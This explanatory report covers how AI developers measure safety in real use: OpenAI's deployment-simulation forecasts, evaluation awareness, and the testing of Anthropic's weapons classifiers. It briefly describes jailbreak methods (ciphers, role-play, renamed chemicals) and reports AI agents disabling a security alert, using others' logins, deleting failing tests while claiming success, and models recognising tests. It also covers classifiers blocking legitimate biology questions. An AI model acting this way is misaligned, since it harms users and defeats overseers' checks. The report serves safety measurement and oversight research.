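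OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. But forecasts that merely repeated the previous model's rates could also correlate strongly, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others.

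For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than reusing the previous rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The previous rate is a good estimate when little changes, but developers cannot use it to predict a change.

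Simulation came closer to the actual rate than Challenging Prompts did in six of the nine categories where the researchers could compare them. On non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the Challenging Prompts, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model was in use but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had made simulation look better. The *p*-value is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were better. For simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts, it was 0.13 with the first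 forecasts, 0.006 with the new ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The evidence for this advantage is therefore weakest for the first forecasts, the only ones the team made entirely before release.

### What a forecast of 10 in 100,000 means

Suppose a developer forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 answers and expects the new model to give 2 million answers a day, which would mean 200 failures a day. About half of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5, which here means between 133 and 300 failures a day. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking could mean 4,200. The developer should worry more about forecasting too low than too high, because all nine GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low.

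Replaying more conversations also makes the estimated failure rate more precise. If 100,000 replayed conversations produce ten failures, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 100,000. With the same observed rate in a million conversations, the range would narrow to about 8 to 12.

A larger sample would not correct the grader's mistakes, however. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a measured failure rate of 10 per 100,000 even if the model never failed. OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release, so the forecast and the measured rate could agree and both be wrong. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

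The rate also doesn't distinguish between minor and serious failures. For a release decision, the most useful comparison is with the old model's rate in the same kind of simulation. If the old model's rate was 3, the developer has good reason to look for a cause before release, but if it was 9, the difference is well within the method's usual error.

### Simulating the product and its tools

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. The model and the conversations were the real ones, so any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the artificial environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's answers in these conversations with its answers in GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of using an older model's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the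 error it added, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect the replay software, which generated answers differently from ChatGPT's own software, a problem they say they have since fixed.

Tools are harder to reproduce, since an AI agent working on a program may make hundreds of tool calls. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate each tool's output.

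The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then gave another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had all of them.

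Employees' sessions are a favourable case for replay because OpenAI had their complete code, which it would often lack for a customer's project. Williams and colleagues also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A new kind of misbehaviour is likely to involve such a path. They found that simulated and real rates of misbehaviour were similar for GPT-5.4, and they forecast that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories.

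### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness could lead a developer to mistake good behaviour under observation for good behaviour in general. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They study metagaming, a broader behaviour in which a model looks beyond the task's scenario and reasons about how someone will grade or supervise its work. Metagaming increased while OpenAI was training o3 and newer models to be more capable.

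Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was real use or a test. An automated monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and a second monitor searched it for metagaming. The staged tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt the model into scheming or cheating.

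| Measure | Real conversations | Staged tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The separate copy judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, about the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The separate copy seemed to recognise staged tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

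The 5.1% measures how recognisable replayed conversations are to a model asked to look for tests, not how often the model became suspicious unprompted. Monitors of the model's reasoning try to measure unprompted suspicion, but they would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that it had. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might notice that it did not write the earlier answers.

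Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. RBC-Ukraine describes an OpenAI finding that models that metagamed more followed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Developers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

### New users, attackers and rare harms

A forecast from past conversations assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Their use may change if the new model can do more or if OpenAI adds a tool to the product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and concluded that evaluations should match real sessions in length as well as in kind.

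The way people use a model also changes while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during that time may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period for their own forecasts.

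The method's limited ability to test resistance to attackers is a more serious gap. The simulation ends after one answer, so nobody can reword a refused request or ask for the rest of a partial answer. The recordings may include attacks, but people wrote them against the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, those forecasts concern average traffic, in which determined attackers are presumably rare, so the result is weak evidence that one turn is enough to test resistance to them.

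Replaying conversations is also likely to miss rare harms. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the model, that failure would happen about ten times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the rates afterwards. This would not help with harms that require a new model's abilities if nothing in the old conversations calls on those abilities.

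The automated audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that model's release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour in advance. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 answers, assuming that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

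### Combining simulation with other methods

OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: static tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Deployment simulation is part of the monitoring approach.

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In one case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*.

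In adversarial auditing, AI agents try to make a model misbehave. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI's auditors found models using another person's login details, deleting checks that held up their work and inventing substitute data without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in use. Rosu and Wang write in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that automated auditors often investigate models in unrealistic ways. When Rosu and Wang rewarded an auditor for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them.

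The methods partly complement each other. An audit can uncover a failure that ordinary conversations rarely provoke, and a simulation can then estimate how common it is, provided it is frequent enough to measure. OpenAI argues that the combination gives stronger evidence than any one method. This is true only where the methods have different weaknesses, and some of their weaknesses overlap. Models may recognise both static tests and audits as tests. Simulation and monitoring can both miss deception if the model's written reasoning no longer reveals its intentions.

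### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

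Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full written reasoning either. Without it, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour in the WildChat test rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. These results suggest that an outsider could compare models from several companies and detect large differences in how often common failures occur. But WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because all its conversations are with ChatGPT. An outsider would also need access to a model before its release to forecast its behaviour, rather than only compare it with other models afterwards.

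Researchers can also examine public conversations without replaying them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from the public collection SWE-chat and from her own organisation, Transluce. She found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. These rates come from real use, but they describe agents that people already have. They are also not comparable with OpenAI's rates per answer, because one session can include many answers and actions.

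Outsiders could learn more by working inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 13 November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations on site and report publicly. They plan to examine how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

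## Classifiers measured on live traffic

Developers can test a classifier on live traffic more easily than they can test a new model, because the classifier only has to score conversations, not take part in them. The fullest public account of such a test covers Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor a year later. Anthropic built several versions and tested them differently, so a good result for one version is often not evidence about another.

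### Training from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules describing what a classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless side includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Anthropic turns the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for each category, then answers them.
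2. Another model removes any examples in which the first one refused anyway.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, some of them several messages long.
4. The researchers add harmless requests written by contractors and train the classifiers on the whole set.

Sharma and colleagues did not use conversations from Anthropic's users as harmless training examples. Live traffic is therefore a demanding test of how often the classifiers wrongly flag harmless requests, because it contains many kinds of request that are missing from the training set.

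After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the chance that the complete answer will be harmful:

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = P(complete answer is harmful | first *t* tokens)

The system stops the answer as soon as *p*<sub>*t*</sub> passes a threshold. The user has already seen the earlier tokens, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer before much of it has appeared. Training it to do so is difficult because the label describes the complete answer, and even a harmful answer may begin with harmless text. Sharma and colleagues first trained on the score at every token, then gradually shifted to the highest score so far, because one high score is enough to end the answer.

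### Testing the first generation

In the first large test, the researchers used a prototype to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws). Of the 405 people they invited, about 183 actively took part. Each tried to find one jailbreak that would work on ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they usually describe the total as more than 3,000. None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

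The prototype refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test shows that a classifier can withstand a long attack if its developer accepts a very high refusal rate, but few people would use such a product. The test also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because of this error, which testing the classifier alone would have missed.

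The most widely quoted results come from a different version with smaller classifiers trained only on chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

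The researchers discarded attacks that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often jailbreaks usually work. They also tested a sample of the prompts people had written to attack the prototype. These succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Both comparisons suggest that the classifiers prevent most attacks that get past refusal training, although both used prompts that were fixed in advance.

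In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it together. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic had announced the first cash prizes on the third day, so money as well as time may explain why the successes came late. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another borderline. It paid the four $55,000 in total. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

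The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four participants spent at least 33 hours on the challenge, and 50 on average. It claims that the jailbroken answers were consistently much less detailed than an unprotected model's. The published scores support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4.

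None of these was the system Anthropic deployed in May 2025. The company says the deployed classifiers are smaller than those in the public challenge and designed to produce fewer false flags, and may therefore be less robust. In the table, "past attacks" are successful jailbreaks from earlier external bounty testing, and a dash means Anthropic reported no such result for that test.

| Version | Attacks by people | Automated tests | Refusals in real traffic |
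|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak | blocked 93.1% of past attacks | about 44% |
| Chemical-weapons version | – | 4.4% of generated attacks succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Public challenge | about 3,700 hours, one universal jailbreak | – | – |
| Candidate for release, May 2025 | several jailbreaks, most giving poor answers | blocked 98.3% of past attacks | – |

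No version in the table was both tested in a long human attack and shown to have an acceptable refusal rate on real traffic, but the next generation was.

### The two-stage system

Attackers had defeated the separate input and output classifiers by making each half of an exchange look harmless. An exchange classifier, which evaluates both halves together, was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation by checking traffic in two stages. A detector that uses little computation scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

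In the final version, Constitutional Classifiers++, the first stage is a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up to produce a score. The researchers average this score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it. In training, they give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, which avoids penalising it for treating the innocent opening of a harmful answer as innocent. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The decision then depends on both scores:

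*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

On recorded attacks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, while two classifiers built from language models made more similar ones.

The researchers compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

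| System | Computation for safeguards (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Refused in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The reduction in computation is the clearest result in the comparison because it is large and Anthropic can measure it directly.

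The improvement in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal jailbreaks. One success in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 successes per thousand queries, which includes the first generation's rate of 0.019. If the final system were no stronger than the first generation, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The company also changed the payment rules and four of the eight questions during the series, and the systems protected different Claude models.

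More skilled attackers might have found more jailbreaks. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got the earlier two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### A month of shadow deployment

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage for another check. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which would have ended in a refusal.

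This is strong evidence about how often the system would interrupt people, because it comes from a month of ordinary use rather than a sample of prompts. It also shows what the system would cost to run, which depends on how much real traffic the probe flags. Shadow deployment lets a developer learn both before refusing any requests, but it cannot show how users would react to a block. Some would reword a legitimate question and get an answer on the second attempt, while others would give up.

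Live measurement also showed that an estimate from public data had overstated refusal rates, by a factor of nearly three in the largest case. For the first three systems in the comparison, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to set the classifiers' thresholds for a refusal rate of 0.1%. The live rates were 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%, probably lower because WildChat users asked for different things than Claude users did.

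Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a share of all queries in a month, for a system that covered a wider range of weapons. A long conversation also gives a classifier more chances to interrupt. At 0.05% per exchange, a ten-exchange conversation would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one flag if the flags were independent.

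The rebuilt first-generation system is a better basis for comparison. Its refusal rate on live traffic was 0.073%, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. Both of Anthropic's intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The new design therefore mainly saved computation.

The company also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the researchers define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, and some of those refused may have been harmful. The difference is small if harmful queries are rare, but it matters to a developer who wants to know what the classifier catches.

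### A base-rate example

Suppose a product handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are truly harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones:

false flags = 0.0005 × 9,999,990 ≈ 5,000

correct flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

About one flag in 530 is correct. Someone who reviewed 100 flagged exchanges a day would need 50 days to read all 5,000 and would find nine or ten harmful ones. Blocking every flagged exchange would stop those nine or ten but also interrupt almost 5,000 legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful exchanges concern a nerve agent, but probably not if they contain insults.

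The same example shows why a flag rate is almost useless for estimating missed harm. In the table, false flags stay the same and only the amount of harm the classifier catches varies.

| Harmful exchanges caught | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.0501% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 0.0501% | 5 |
| none | 0 | 5,000 | 0.0500% | 10 |

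A classifier that caught nothing would have almost the same flag rate as one that caught nearly everything. Chance alone would typically change the number of false flags by about 70 from one period to the next, far more than the nine or ten correct flags that the better classifier would add. A developer watching only the flag rate could therefore miss that attackers had found a way around the classifier.

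The figure of 10 harmful exchanges is an assumption. If there were 1,000, about 950 of 5,950 flags would be correct, or roughly one in six. Reviewing a few hundred flagged exchanges would be enough to tell these two cases apart. The review would also give the developer a minimum for the amount of harmful traffic, but it would not show how much the classifier missed.

### Looking for what the classifier missed

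To estimate missed harm, a developer can have people or a stronger model review exchanges that the classifier let through. Random samples work for common problems, such as the hateful content that OpenAI's graders counted in GPT-5.4's answers. Rare harms are much harder to find this way. If the classifier in the example caught half of the harmful exchanges, five would remain among 10 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 4.5 million.

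Finding no harmful exchanges in a smaller sample is only weak reassurance. If a sample of 10,000 contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 in 10 million.

Reviewers can find more missed harm by sampling traffic where it is more likely, such as the 5.5% that the probe in Anthropic's two-stage system flagged but the second stage cleared. If all the missed harm were there, each exchange they read would be about 18 times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random. But they would never see attacks that the probe scored as safe, and an attacker who understood the system would try to get that score.

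Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers on stored conversations. These offline classifiers can use more computation because they do not have to keep up with an answer as the model writes it. The company also suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger the live classifiers. This is promising because most attackers fail many times before they succeed, and the failures could lead reviewers to a successful attack that no classifier flagged. It would work less well against someone who developed the attack on another model or spread the attempts over many accounts.

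People can judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems can, but they are slow, and their work raises privacy problems. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated classifiers are not confident enough or the context is complex. Such reviews help a company estimate how many of its flags are correct, but they reveal missed harm only if reviewers also read unflagged content.

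### Bounties on deployed classifiers

In a bounty programme, the developer knows that participants are trying to break the classifier and pays them to report their successes, so it does not have to find those successes among millions of harmless exchanges. Anthropic's safeguards report describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of the company's live defences. A skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour.

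Anthropic launched one programme in 2025 to test an updated set of classifiers, so that it could fix weaknesses before release. Its standing programme covers deployed systems and tests the complete product, including any software errors around the classifiers. The standing programme can also produce new evidence as attackers learn how the safeguards work.

A developer can also use bounties to test its monitoring. Anthropic planned to run its offline classifiers on bounty traffic to see whether they detected the participants who got past the live ones. If participants reported 20 successful jailbreaks and the monitors had independently detected 15, the monitors' catch rate for attacks of that kind would be about 75%. This comes closer to measuring missed harm than any flag rate does. But bounty participants have no reason to hide from the monitors, so the catch rate for real attackers would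 probably be lower.

A lack of jailbreak reports could mean that the classifiers are strong, that few people are trying to break them, or that a jailbreak is worth more to its finder than the reward. Anthropic said it would track the number of active participants and might raise payments if too few took part. It also hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that nobody has reported to it. In May 2025, it forecast that highly effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Reports and this monitoring could provide the data to check that forecast.

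The number of reported jailbreaks is also hard to interpret without knowing their severity. When Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to discover. The scale is an early draft, but it would help developers distinguish dangerous jailbreaks from trivial ones.

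### How much legitimate use to block

Constitutional Classifiers++ has a low flag rate partly because its target is narrow. Anthropic does not intend its weapons safeguards to prevent jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are widely available. A developer that covers more subjects or lowers the threshold will block more legitimate requests.

Anthropic says it deliberately made Claude Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, according to Anthropic, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger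 the switch, though the model later answered the question normally.

Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early company figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions included such a switch. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure, and a rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per exchange. If sessions averaged 20 exchanges and the true figure was close to 5%, the classifiers would have interrupted at least 0.25% of exchanges, five times the rate in the 2025 shadow deployment.

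A classifier with a low average flag rate can still wrongly flag a large share of a small group's requests. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a weapons classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions. If one exchange in 500 were of this kind and the classifier flagged nothing else, the overall flag rate would be only about 0.04%, but biologists would lose more than a sixth of their requests. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from the live classifiers when their work requires it, which reduces the problem for organisations that can pass the vetting. Flag rates for each subject would show how much of the problem remains.

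Users can report a false positive only if they know a safeguard has intervened, so a developer would receive hardly any complaints about a hidden safeguard. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against some uses in developing advanced language models. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that false positives might increase while it adjusted the classifiers to new threats. Even when safeguards are visible, complaints are a poor measure of false positives, since many users will not bother to report them.

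### Other developers and outside checks

Other large developers use similar safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines it. The Frontier Model Forum lists Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, two families of classifiers that other companies can download. It describes their size and design but gives no flag rates from live traffic to compare with Anthropic's 0.05%. The flag rate of a downloadable classifier would depend on each company's product, users and chosen threshold.

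OpenAI's published rates for GPT-5.4 come from real use, but they measure how often the model gave harmful or dishonest answers, while Anthropic's flag rate measures how often a safeguard would have stopped an exchange. A product could have a low rate on one measure and a high rate on the other. Comparing the two companies would require both figures from each, for the same subjects and in the same units.

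Outsiders have tested the robustness of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the classifiers, but do not report each group's results separately. In its later leaderboard, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among a fixed set of attacks. Outside red-teamers cannot check the flag rate, because they see only their own conversations.

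Checking the flag rate would require access to the company's records. An assessor working inside the company, as Transluce is set to do at OpenAI, could recalculate the rate and have specialists judge a random sample of the flagged exchanges. If only 2 of 500 were harmful, nearly all of the 0.05% would be legitimate exchanges flagged by mistake. The assessor could also send known attacks through the live product, without warning the people who monitor it, and count how many they caught.

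## Refusal training observed in use

Anthropic could measure its weapons classifiers on live traffic because a developer can switch a classifier off or run it without acting on its decisions. Refusal training is part of the model, so removing it means making a different model. Developers do this for internal tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes biology results from a "helpful-only" version of the company's flagship. But releasing such a version to the public would be dangerous, so researchers cannot observe what happens when ordinary users have a model without the training.

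Refusal training is also harder to measure than a classifier, because a developer can count a classifier's decisions, but someone has to judge whether a trained model's answer was safe. For both reasons, there is little evidence from real use about the effect of refusal training on its own, although it is the most widely used safeguard. As a substitute, developers give old and new models the same real prompts, compare live conversations before and after an update, or have a new model take over real conversations that went badly.

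### Safe-completions

The most careful comparison on real prompts concerns a change in how OpenAI trains models to handle dangerous requests. Its older method taught a model to judge the request, then either comply or refuse. OpenAI had trained its reasoning model o3 this way. When asked about a firing circuit for pyrotechnics, o3 gave full details in response to one wording and refused another that sought the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns a reward of

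*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, while a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it. A refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives also counts as somewhat helpful. OpenAI used safe-completions in all its GPT-5 models.

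Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, data and ability as well as safety training. They also compared a controlled pair of models that differed only in safety training. Each model answered about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts four times, and another model graded the answers. The prompts covered subjects such as crime, hate and private data. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new safety training improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on malicious ones.

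Three to five reviewers then compared each pair of answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They didn't know which model had written each answer and hadn't seen OpenAI's content policy. The table shows how often they rated an answer safe and how often they found it more helpful than the other; the remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

| Models | Safe, old training | Safe, new training | More helpful, old training | More helpful, new training |
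|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The new models' unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled pair is good evidence that a change in training, rather than a more capable model, improved the answers. Most of the improvement was in helpfulness, and the reviewers' safety scores differed by only three points. The experiment compares two kinds of safety training, so it doesn't show how much harm either prevents. As in deployment simulation, the people who wrote the prompts couldn't respond to the new answers.

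### Production benchmarks

The Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, allow a simpler comparison of successive models. These benchmarks consist of the Challenging Prompts that OpenAI also compared with deployment simulation. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not violate OpenAI's policies, as reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of three models in its family, and the earlier models are the "Thinking" versions.

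| Model | Hate | Violent wrongdoing | Self-harm | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.2 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 70.8 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.6 performs about as well as its predecessors except on gore. Even that exception is uncertain for Sol. All the gore scores are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a set of about 65 prompts. If so, Sol failed only six more prompts than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, which scored 60.0% and 58.5%.

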